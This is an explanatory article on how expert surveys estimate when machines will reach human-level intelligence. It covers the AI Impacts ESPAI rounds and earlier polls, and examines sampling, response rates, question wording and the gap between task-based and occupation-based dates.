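# How expert estimates of when machines will reach human-level intelligence are gathered and communicated to the public

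## What is being estimated and how it reaches the public

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is an estimate of when machines will reach a stated level of ability, usually one comparable to that of humans. Researchers have collected such estimates from experts since 1972, mostly by questionnaire. The estimates now appear in news stories and in campaigns about the risks of AI, often reduced to a single year.

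One such year, 2047, comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal, in the third of four rounds so far of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in October 2025, with the same title and the same 2047 estimate. That year is one point on a curve showing how the estimated probability changes over time, not a prediction that the machines will arrive in 2047.

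### Reading the curve

If *T* is the year of arrival, a cumulative curve plots *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*), the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. The curve can never fall, since anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The 2023 curve passes through 10% at 2027 and 50% at 2047. The paper's abstract gives those two dates. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running table of surveys that the group last updated in January 2024, gives 2186 as the 90% date.

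The probability for a stretch of years is the curve's value at the end minus its value at the start. The curve puts 40% on the twenty years from 2027 to 2047, and another 40% on the 139 years from 2047 to 2186. The last 10% covers everything after 2186, including never. People who hear only "2047" don't learn that the curve rises steeply early on and then has a long tail.

The curve gives a 90% chance that 2027 will end without such machines, so that outcome wouldn't refute it. But someone who believed the curve would then need to remove the 10% assigned to dates through 2027 and rescale the rest to total 100%. Their new 50% date would be the year when the original curve reaches 55%, somewhat after 2047. The 50% date therefore gets a little later as time passes without such machines, even if nobody learns anything new about AI.

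AI Impacts drew a curve for each of the 1,714 people who answered this question and averaged the curves. The spread of the average curve therefore reflects both individual respondents' uncertainty and their disagreements with one another. On the published graph, the band around the 2023 average is narrow, and narrower than in 2022. Grace and colleagues warn that this reflects only the larger sample, which makes the estimate of the average more precise, and not growing agreement among respondents.

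### What is supposed to arrive

The 2023 question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is the qualification, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. They also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the 2047 date does not account for wars or, presumably, a deliberate halt to research, if that counts as a disruption.

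AI Impacts asked other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimated date for a 50% chance of FAOL was 2116, even though the milestone sounds nearly the same as human-level intelligence.

The term most people meet in the news is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine with broad human-level ability but has no more precise standard definition. The meaning of the abbreviation HLMI also varies. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) used it for a machine able to do most jobs no worse than a "typical human," a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than all human workers. A survey of machine-learning researchers in late 2019 asked about machines able to do "every or almost every task" that humans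 can do now, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 50% chance of such machines by 2060. Inferring a trend from these dates is risky because part of any change comes from the differing definitions.

An obvious test for human-level intelligence is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it takes it for a human. AI Impacts points out that some people take this to mean only holding an ordinary conversation, so two experts who both forecast "passing the Turing test" may have different feats in mind. Experts also disagree about what passing would show. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, asked specialists about four milestones, including the Turing test and Nobel-quality science. One respondent thought the Nobel milestone would be easier, because a machine in a Turing test has to hide whatever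 it does better than people. Another thought a program might pass a third-grade school exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

Müller and Bostrom also had trouble defining their target. They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because it was hard to define and put off some potential respondents, and they described the target in terms of jobs instead. One expert still wrote back that he or she could not say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in.

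The stricter AI Impacts definition removes that ambiguity but is hard to verify. Nobody has a list of every task to check machines against. And because the definition concerns what is feasible, it could be met for some time before any company built or sold machines that demonstrated it. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that HLMI has arrived.

### The surveys before 2016

Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published the earliest known poll. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They estimated how many years would pass before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" existed. Michie says almost nothing about method, and AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, considers it unclear whether he ran the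 poll himself.

Müller and Bostrom reprint the figures as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, not 100, so they are almost certainly head counts. If so, 44 of 62 people, about 71%, answered fifty years or more.

The median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, further off than the thirty to forty years typical of surveys since, as Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism*. This may surprise readers who have heard that early AI researchers always thought success was close. Grace cautions that there seem to have been only five possible answers, so people who would have said thirty-five may have rounded up. Even so, her evidence fits poorly with Müller and Bostrom's remark that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whenever one asks.

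No comparable survey followed for about three decades. In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked attendees when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years" and 50 for "never." Plotted as cumulative probability over time, an answer of "never" stays at zero, so an average that includes such answers may level off below 100%.

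The mood was very different in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for people who work on general intelligence directly. Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 of the participants, all but four of whom said they were actively doing AI research. For passing a Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists median dates of 2020 (10%), 2040 (50%) and 2075 (90%). The survey also asked what would change if the field received $100 billion a year. Very little, it turned out: the dates moved by only a few years, and several respondents thought so much money would slow things down. (Some questionnaires said $1 billion, thanks to a typo.)

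To get a broader sample, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013. They got 170 responses, counting a person once for each group they belonged to. The table gives each group's median year for each probability.

| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
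| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the overall date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040. The AGI conference-goers, who supplied 42% of the responses, also gave 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The abstract sensibly gives the range "2040-2050," though a single year is easier to quote.

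The choice of average matters even more. The mean year given for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because answers could be no earlier than 2012 but as late as 5000. Even the mean leaves out the 4.1% who answered "never" to this question and the 16.5% who did so for a 90% chance.

### From the survey to the reader

Survey researchers, such as those at AI Impacts, and forecasting bodies collect the estimates that later reach the public. The forecasting bodies question the same respondents repeatedly. One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records who answer questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round.

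Advocates publicise the results. They are people and organisations that want governments or the public to take advanced AI seriously, usually because they consider it dangerous. Journalists also report the results, sometimes from the advocates and sometimes straight from the paper. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* used one point on the 2023 curve for its headline, though the article also covered FAOL. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared the experts' views with those of company leaders, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, who had spoken of 2026 or 2027. Amodei's phrase was "better than almost all humans at almost all things," which differs from the surveys' definition of HLMI, so a reader could easily attribute the gap to optimism when it is partly due to the different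 definitions.

The audiences at the far end range from legislators to people who glance at a headline. The roles overlap a good deal. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the AGI-09 survey team's journal article, concluded that human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration. The team had told readers of *h+ Magazine* much the same thing a year earlier, in livelier language. Bostrom was both a survey author and the author of a book on superintelligence, which the invitations to his survey mentioned.

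Advocates care about dates because they want to know how much time is left to prepare. If a safety research programme or a new body of law takes *L* years to put in place, what matters is the probability that the machines arrive within *L* years, which one can read off the curve. On the 2023 figures, a programme begun that year had a 10% chance of finishing too late if it needed four years, and a 50% chance if it needed 24. The 10% date may well be more useful for this purpose than the better-known 50% date. Some survey researchers share the motive. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, call accurate timelines "necessary" for preparing policy.

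Some of the people who ran or reported the surveys have themselves questioned whether anyone can supply accurate timelines. Michie wrote in 1973 that there was no objective basis for prediction and that one could only record samples of opinion. Half a century later, Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth. They defend the survey on the grounds that everyone has to rely on educated guesses and that their respondents' guesses are at least informed.

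Other critics object to the choice of respondents. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, complained that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and that the largest group came from an AGI conference. AI Impacts accepts the general worry, noting that people who expect a project to succeed early are more likely to join it, and that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

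Walsh also reports a 2016 poll by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years," meaning after 2041, and 25% chose "never." Most of these answers are compatible with the 2040 estimate from Müller and Bostrom's respondents, which was for a lower bar than superintelligence. The 25% who chose "never" do disagree with that estimate.

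There is also a suspicion that the people running these surveys want a particular answer. Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on reducing risks from AI, paid for the 2023 survey. That is a reason to examine the method closely, but it is not evidence that anyone distorted the results, and people with an interest in the answer can favour late dates as easily as early ones. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity. Participants held that it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research on society. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this was disingenuous and partly motivated by fear for their funding.

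## Who is asked and who answers

Nobody can say what wider group Michie's 67 computer scientists represented. AI Impacts, by contrast, has published most of its procedure for ESPAI, from how it chose conferences to how it handled the replies.

### Drawing the sample

AI Impacts counts as an expert anyone who has recently published at certain venues, which in machine learning are mostly conferences rather than journals. The 2016 and 2022 rounds drew on two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added a third (ICLR), two conferences that cover a wider range of AI (AAAI and IJCAI), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). The rule is easy to check and gives the surveyors no say over individuals. But it gives a student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it excludes researchers who haven't published recently.

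The surveyors then have to find the authors' email addresses. According to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts randomly divided the authors from the two 2021 conferences between its own survey and another team's, and searched papers, public data and the records of earlier surveys for addresses. For the next round, it listed everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found addresses for 20,066 people, or 92% of the list, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

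To decide whether to pay respondents, AI Impacts put the addresses in random order and offered payment to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The main invitations went out on 15 October 2023 and the survey closed nine days later. Of the 20,066 emails, 1,607 bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

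Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, described its methodology in more detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. In 2022, 8–9% of recipients replied before repeated reminders brought the rate to about 17%. People who reply only after several reminders are probably less interested in the subject than those who reply at once, so reminders may make a sample more representative as well as larger.

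In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent only some of the questions, so 1,714 people answered the one about high-level machine intelligence and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor. People who saw an ordinary question answered it 96% of the time on average, and 95% of respondents reached the final page, although some critics took the smaller totals for some questions as a sign that respondents had skipped them or given up.

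The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that for the 2024 round AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and received 2,052 answers. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 answers. It was right to remove them, but they made up 23% of the answers, which suggests that something went badly wrong when the addresses were collected. The exclusion is also a little awkward because, in the *FAQ*, Grace criticised a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for excluding about 20% of completed questionnaires.

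### Four rounds, four dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results of the first round. AI Impacts conducted the fourth in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old.

| Fieldwork | Venues | Invitations | Response rate | Respondents analysed | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | – | somewhat higher than in 2023 | 352 | 2061 |
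| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 17% | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | the same six | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts wrongly describes its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time on a web page that also lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

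Portfolio gives 2059 as the 50% date from the 2022 round, while the surveyors' peer-reviewed paper gives 2060. Both years describe the same forecast. Grace and colleagues put the combined forecast at 37 years, which gives 2059 when added to 2022. The difference is probably due to rounding, though the paper doesn't say so. The fieldwork took place in the middle of the year, so a forecast of slightly more than 37 years would round to 2060. The year to cite is 2060, because the surveyors print it in their paper and use it when they say that the date moved by 13 years. Using 2059 would make the move 12 years, which is not a meaningful difference.

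The response rates are not quite comparable either. The 15% for 2023 leaves out emails that bounced, whereas the 10% for 2024 appears to be 2,052 divided by all 19,874 addresses. The 2023 rate is 13.8% when calculated the same way, so participation fell between the two rounds, but by less than it appears from the table.

The estimated dates hardly moved in the six years after 2016, then jumped 13 years earlier in little more than one. An obvious explanation is that ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the other advances of that year changed researchers' minds. The jump could also have come from a change in the sample. Grace and colleagues tested for this by comparing the two rounds among respondents who had named the year for a 50% probability, using a test that limits the influence of extreme answers. A difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance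 about once in ten thousand tries (*p* = .0001). The four extra venues don't explain the jump either, since researchers who published there gave answers similar to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

The people publishing at these venues may have changed. AI Impacts draws a new list for each round, so it compares one year's authors with another's, some of whom may have entered the field because they were excited about recent progress. Separating changes of mind from changes in who was asked would require questioning the same people again, as LEAP does.

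If enthusiasts were equally over-represented in every round, each date would be too early, but the change between dates could still be roughly right. That is less safe to assume for the change from 2047 to 2042, because it is smaller and the response rate fell at the same time.

### Testing for participation bias

In 2023 AI Impacts tried to find out whether the people who answered differed from those who didn't. It looked up what it could about many non-respondents and compared response rates across groups. Most groups responded at similar rates, but women were only 66% as likely to take part as the average person on the list, authors with more than 1,000 citations 69% as likely, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia 84% as likely.

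A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of everyone invited, responds at *r* times the overall rate, and on average gives a date *d* years later than everyone else does. Its members then make up only *pr* of the respondents, and the sample's average date is too early by

*p*(1 − *r*)*d* years.

Women were about a tenth of the people invited, so for them *p*(1 − *r*) is 0.1 × 0.34, or 0.034. Even if women predicted dates 20 years later than men did, a hypothetical and rather large gap, their low participation would shift the average by only about eight months.

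The error goes the other way for people who studied in Asia. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who studied in North America did, so their missing answers make the combined date too late. If they were half of everyone invited and gave dates 30 years earlier than the rest (both figures are again invented), the average would be 2.4 years too late. These sums are only a rough guide to the size of the error, because the published 50% dates come from averaging whole curves, not single years. Still, they suggest that imbalances of this kind can't move the date from 2047 to, say, 2080.

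The effect of seniority is harder to judge because the published comparison covers risk rather than dates. AI Impacts says that seniority made little difference to whether people gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Among all respondents, 57.8% did so, compared with 59.0% of those with more than 1,000 citations. But the figure was 48.0% among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field, so more experienced respondents may also differ on timing.

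The test also can't rule out bias from people's views about when HLMI will arrive, because those views usually can't be looked up online as gender and citation counts often can. If people who expect HLMI soon are more likely to answer, to the same degree across genders, seniority levels and regions, then all the groups will respond at similar rates and the result will still be biased.

On the 2023 curve, respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 50% by 2047, but only 15% of the people invited to take the survey responded. If every non-respondent would have said 0%, the average for everyone invited would be 7.5%, and if every one of them would have said 100%, it would be 92.5%. Neither extreme is plausible, but even a modest difference in non-respondents' views would matter because they outnumber respondents by almost six to one. If they would have said 40% on average, for example, the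 average for everyone invited would be 41.5%, and it would not reach 50% until some years after 2047.

### Objections and replies

The low response rate drew criticism as soon as the 2023 results were published. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an illustrated summary of the findings, argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had.

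Grace replies in the *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is ordinary or better for a survey of this kind. She cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which recruited AI researchers by similar methods, got 4%. This is a fair defence of the surveyors' diligence but a weaker one of the result, because 85% of the people contacted still did not answer. Grace suggests that future surveys pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect, which would be more informative. If the people who answered because of the extra money gave the same dates as everyone else, there would be much less reason to worry about the missing answers.

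Grace responds at length to the suspicion that people take part because they care about the topic, but mainly for the questions about human extinction. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and varying the logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations made no systematic difference to the response rate. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Respondents who had given those impacts little or very little thought reported a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This last comparison seems to meet the objection, at least for the risk figure, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey out of interest in it.

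The estimates of timing are less protected from self-selection than the answers about risk. People invited to a survey about "the future of AI progress" can't tell that it will ask about risk, but they can tell that it concerns how AI will advance. Someone who thinks progress is about to transform the world may well find that more inviting than someone who expects little to happen for decades. It would be useful to know whether people who had thought little about the subject also gave the same dates as everyone else, but the *FAQ* does not report this.

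Some people also decline to take part on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Only twelve out of many thousands did. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, which between them included advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems." Twelve replies are too few to show how common such motives are.

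If optimists are more likely to enter a field, as AI Impacts acknowledges, a survey of that field would over-represent them even if everyone answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats the warning.

AI Impacts doesn't test whether its respondents forecast well. Grace concedes that their answers differ so widely that the typical individual must be fairly inaccurate, but says the group's combined answer could still be good. She also repeats the defence that policy has to rest on somebody's guesses. That justifies collecting the estimates, but not relying on the exact year.

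Grace responds to the worry about funders by saying that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please the funders.

The *FAQ* doesn't answer an objection that has become more pressing since 2016, that the survey misses many of the people building the most advanced systems. According to Portfolio, the 2024 report itself says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Payments and reminders can't fix this, because people who don't publish are never invited.

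It isn't obvious whether this makes the estimated date earlier or later. Employees of these companies may know about results that outsiders haven't seen, and the heads of the companies tend to give early dates, so including more of their researchers might well make the estimate earlier. But an earlier date would not necessarily be more accurate, because those researchers' careers, and often their money, depend on rapid progress. If the gap has widened with each round, it also distorts the trend, since later samples would be missing more of these people than earlier ones.

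### A poll of 103 researchers

Many polls that reach the news are much smaller. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's Romanian news report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

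Twenty-three people said that AGI already existed, 25 expected it within two years and 20 expected it in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI by about 2031, more than a decade before the latest ESPAI date. However, the Cybernews definition is much easier to meet than that of HLMI, and Cybernews counted people who picked a period, whereas AI Impacts averaged the probabilities that each person assigned. The gap therefore does not show that researchers have brought their estimates forward by a decade since December 2024.

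For a random sample of 103, the usual 95% margin of error around 22.3% is

1.96 × √(0.223 × 0.777 / 103) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points either way. So even under ideal conditions the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. And the formula covers only the luck of the draw. The respondents were people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, including preprints, which are papers that authors post without peer review. Nobody has a complete list of such people from which to draw at random, and a larger number of volunteers would not solve that problem.

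The poll shows that more than one or two people who write AI papers think AGI has already arrived. It can't establish whether a fifth of the field agrees, but a survey that asks only *when* AGI will arrive should still let people answer that it already has.

Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Of the 103 respondents, 20 (19.4%) said that current methods were enough to reach AGI, but 23 said that AGI already existed. If everyone answered both questions, at least three people said that AGI existed without saying outright that current methods were enough. They may have been among the 26.2% who said that those methods might be enough.

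## How the question is worded

AI Impacts varied the wording of the questions it gave researchers in the 2023 ESPAI, partly to find out whether changes that shouldn't matter would affect the answers. Some of these changes shifted the answers by decades. Because researchers were assigned to the versions at random, differences that large are very unlikely to be due to who was in each group.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

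Half of the respondents got fixed-probability questions throughout, and the other half got fixed-years questions. In substance, the questions were:

- Fixed probability: in how many years will there be a 50% chance that HLMI exists?
- Fixed years: what is the chance that HLMI will exist 20 years from now?

Fixed-probability questions ask how many years it will take for the chance of human-level machine intelligence to reach a given level, while fixed-years questions ask how likely it is to arrive within a given number of years. A respondent with a settled view should produce the same cumulative probability curve in both formats. For example, someone who answers "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years.

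*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the raw answers from 2023 to show that the two groups' forecasts did not match. In the fixed-probability group, the median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. In the fixed-years group, they were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years, so the times given for a 10% and a 50% chance were both twice as long.

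The averaged curves also differ by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues report a 50% date 17 years ahead for the fixed-probability group and 34 years ahead for the fixed-years group, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

The same thing happens with more familiar milestones. When asked how likely it was that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. But of the people asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named a year before 2043.

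Earlier surveys found the same effect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that fixed-years wording also gave later dates for every prediction question in the 2016 survey and in the pilot studies. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found in *Forecasting AI Progress* that fixed-probability questions made timelines 57% shorter, which would turn an estimate of 40 years into about 17. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave much shorter timelines than those who had studied in North America, but when the model included question wording along with respondents' personal characteristics, only the wording was a significant predictor.

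It is not clear why this happens. Respondents may take the years in the question as a hint about what is reasonable, and give a low probability for the first, a moderate one for the next and about even odds for the last. The medians of 10%, 30% and 50% would fit that explanation. But people who got fixed-years questions about full automation of labor, with nearly the same years, gave medians of 0%, 2% and 10%, so they can't simply have been following this pattern. If the years do act as hints, it matters which years were used, and accounts of the 2016 survey disagree. The original paper says the surveyors asked about 10, 25 and 50 years, while Zhang and colleagues say 10, 20 and 40.

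The 2016 surveyors averaged the two formats because they found that earlier forecasting research had documented the difference between them without showing which is more accurate. That is reasonable, but it makes comparisons with other surveys harder. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, and their median for a 50% chance was 2040. The closest equivalent from 2023 is the median of the raw fixed-probability answers, which was 20 years, or 2043, rather than 2047. The two medians, from surveys a decade apart, therefore differ by only three years, even though the 2023 respondents were estimating a date for machines that meet a far more demanding standard.

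### Every task or every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the estimates much more. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the surveyors first explained that an occupation counts as automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers." FAOL arrives when machines that meet this standard "could be built" for every occupation. For both questions, the surveyors told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

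These are the 50% dates, with those for 2024 taken from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026):

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The order is the wrong way round. If a job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every job, so HLMI implies FAOL. The probability of FAOL by any given year should then be at least as high as the probability of HLMI:

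P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) is, if anything, slightly easier to satisfy than that of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because it requires only that suitable machines "could be built." Yet respondents put FAOL later in all four rounds. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were ten years apart (2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL), and the dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart.

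The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so a reader could have concluded either that nothing had changed or that researchers had become much more cautious. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, but the proportional changes were similar. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL from 142 to 93, or about 35% in both cases. Respondents seem to have agreed on the size of the change even though their estimates of the remaining time differed enormously.

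The 2023 survey had a third set of questions, in which AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace into the future gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly favours the HLMI date, because each answer concerns a single area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

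### Possible explanations for the gap

Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the gap between HLMI and FAOL estimates arose because more sceptical people got the FAOL question. Adamczewski shows that the gap exists within both the fixed-years and fixed-probability formats, so mixing the two doesn't explain it either. Among people asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. These are raw answers, so curve-fitting can't explain the gap.

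The questions that came before FAOL are a more promising explanation. Before asking about all occupations, Grace and colleagues asked the FAOL respondents when machines could fully take over four of them: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also asked respondents to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to say when that would happen. FAOL can't come before the hardest job is automatable, and these respondents had just estimated when a very hard one would be. HLMI likewise can't come before machines can do the hardest task, but nobody had asked the HLMI respondents to think of one. The FAOL answers may therefore be more careful, or dwelling on a single difficult job may have made people too pessimistic.

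A similar gap appears for one job that the surveyors chose themselves, so the search for the hardest job probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 74 years, but a 50% chance of automating the job of AI researcher within about 124 years. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. Yet HLMI would surely have to be able to do AI research. So either something about the word "occupation" leads respondents to give later dates, or researchers think their own job is unusually hard when asked about it specifically.

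The HLMI question also included a condition that the FAOL question lacked, namely that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." People asked about FAOL were free to allow for wars and other disasters, which would make their dates later. But this can account for only part of the gap. By Adamczewski's calculation with the surveyors' own method, the average FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve has already passed 50%. Suppose the two questions describe the same event and a disruption would rule it out completely before 2051. To bring 50% down to 20%, respondents would have to think that such a disruption was at least 60% likely, since

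(1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2.

If the disruption made the event less likely but not impossible, the figure would have to be even higher. It is hard to believe that machine-learning researchers were that pessimistic on average.

Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. "All tasks" suggests a list of abilities, but "all occupations" suggests a world without jobs, which laws, unions and customers could delay for a long time. Even careful readers of the published results have made this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment," which respondents were told to disregard. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a Spanish-language news article, explains the difference between 2047 and 2116 by pointing out that jobs needn't vanish as soon as machines surpass people. Respondents could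 have misread the question in the same way, though these examples don't show how many did.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They report no experiment testing whether the preceding questions, the missing condition or the meaning of "occupation" contributes to it. Such an experiment would cost little compared with the survey itself. AI Impacts could ask some respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions, ask others to name the hardest task before they answer about HLMI, and give everyone the same condition.

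Respondents may also not read definitions closely. The 2019 survey set a lower bar than ESPAI, requiring machines to do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks) that are economically relevant" better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 surveyors had expected a less demanding definition to give an earlier date, other things being equal. Yet the 50% date in 2019 was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 answers when Zhang and colleagues reanalysed them by the same method. Researchers may have moved their estimates later between the surveys, cancelling out the effect of the easier definition. Weak evidence for this comes from 49 people who took both surveys and saw the stricter definition each time. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. A simpler possibility is that many respondents took the question to be about something like "human-level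 AI" and answered without attending to the exact definition.

### One date or two

Adamczewski argues that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are two wordings of one question and that the headline result should combine them. When he combines them and also changes how the answers are averaged, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He points out that the surveyors already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probability answers, so they can't object in principle to merging answers. He also thinks publishing two dates lets people choose the one they like. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, he found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither.

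That count is small, but it suggests that the later date tends to be left out. The case for merging the HLMI and FAOL answers is weaker. Fixed-years and fixed-probability questions describe the same event by definition, but HLMI and FAOL do so only if respondents understood them as intended, which is in doubt. If some respondents were answering about the end of paid work, the merged date of 2073 doesn't refer to any single event. Adamczewski claims only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement. Reporting both dates together seems safer, even if the sentence is clumsier.

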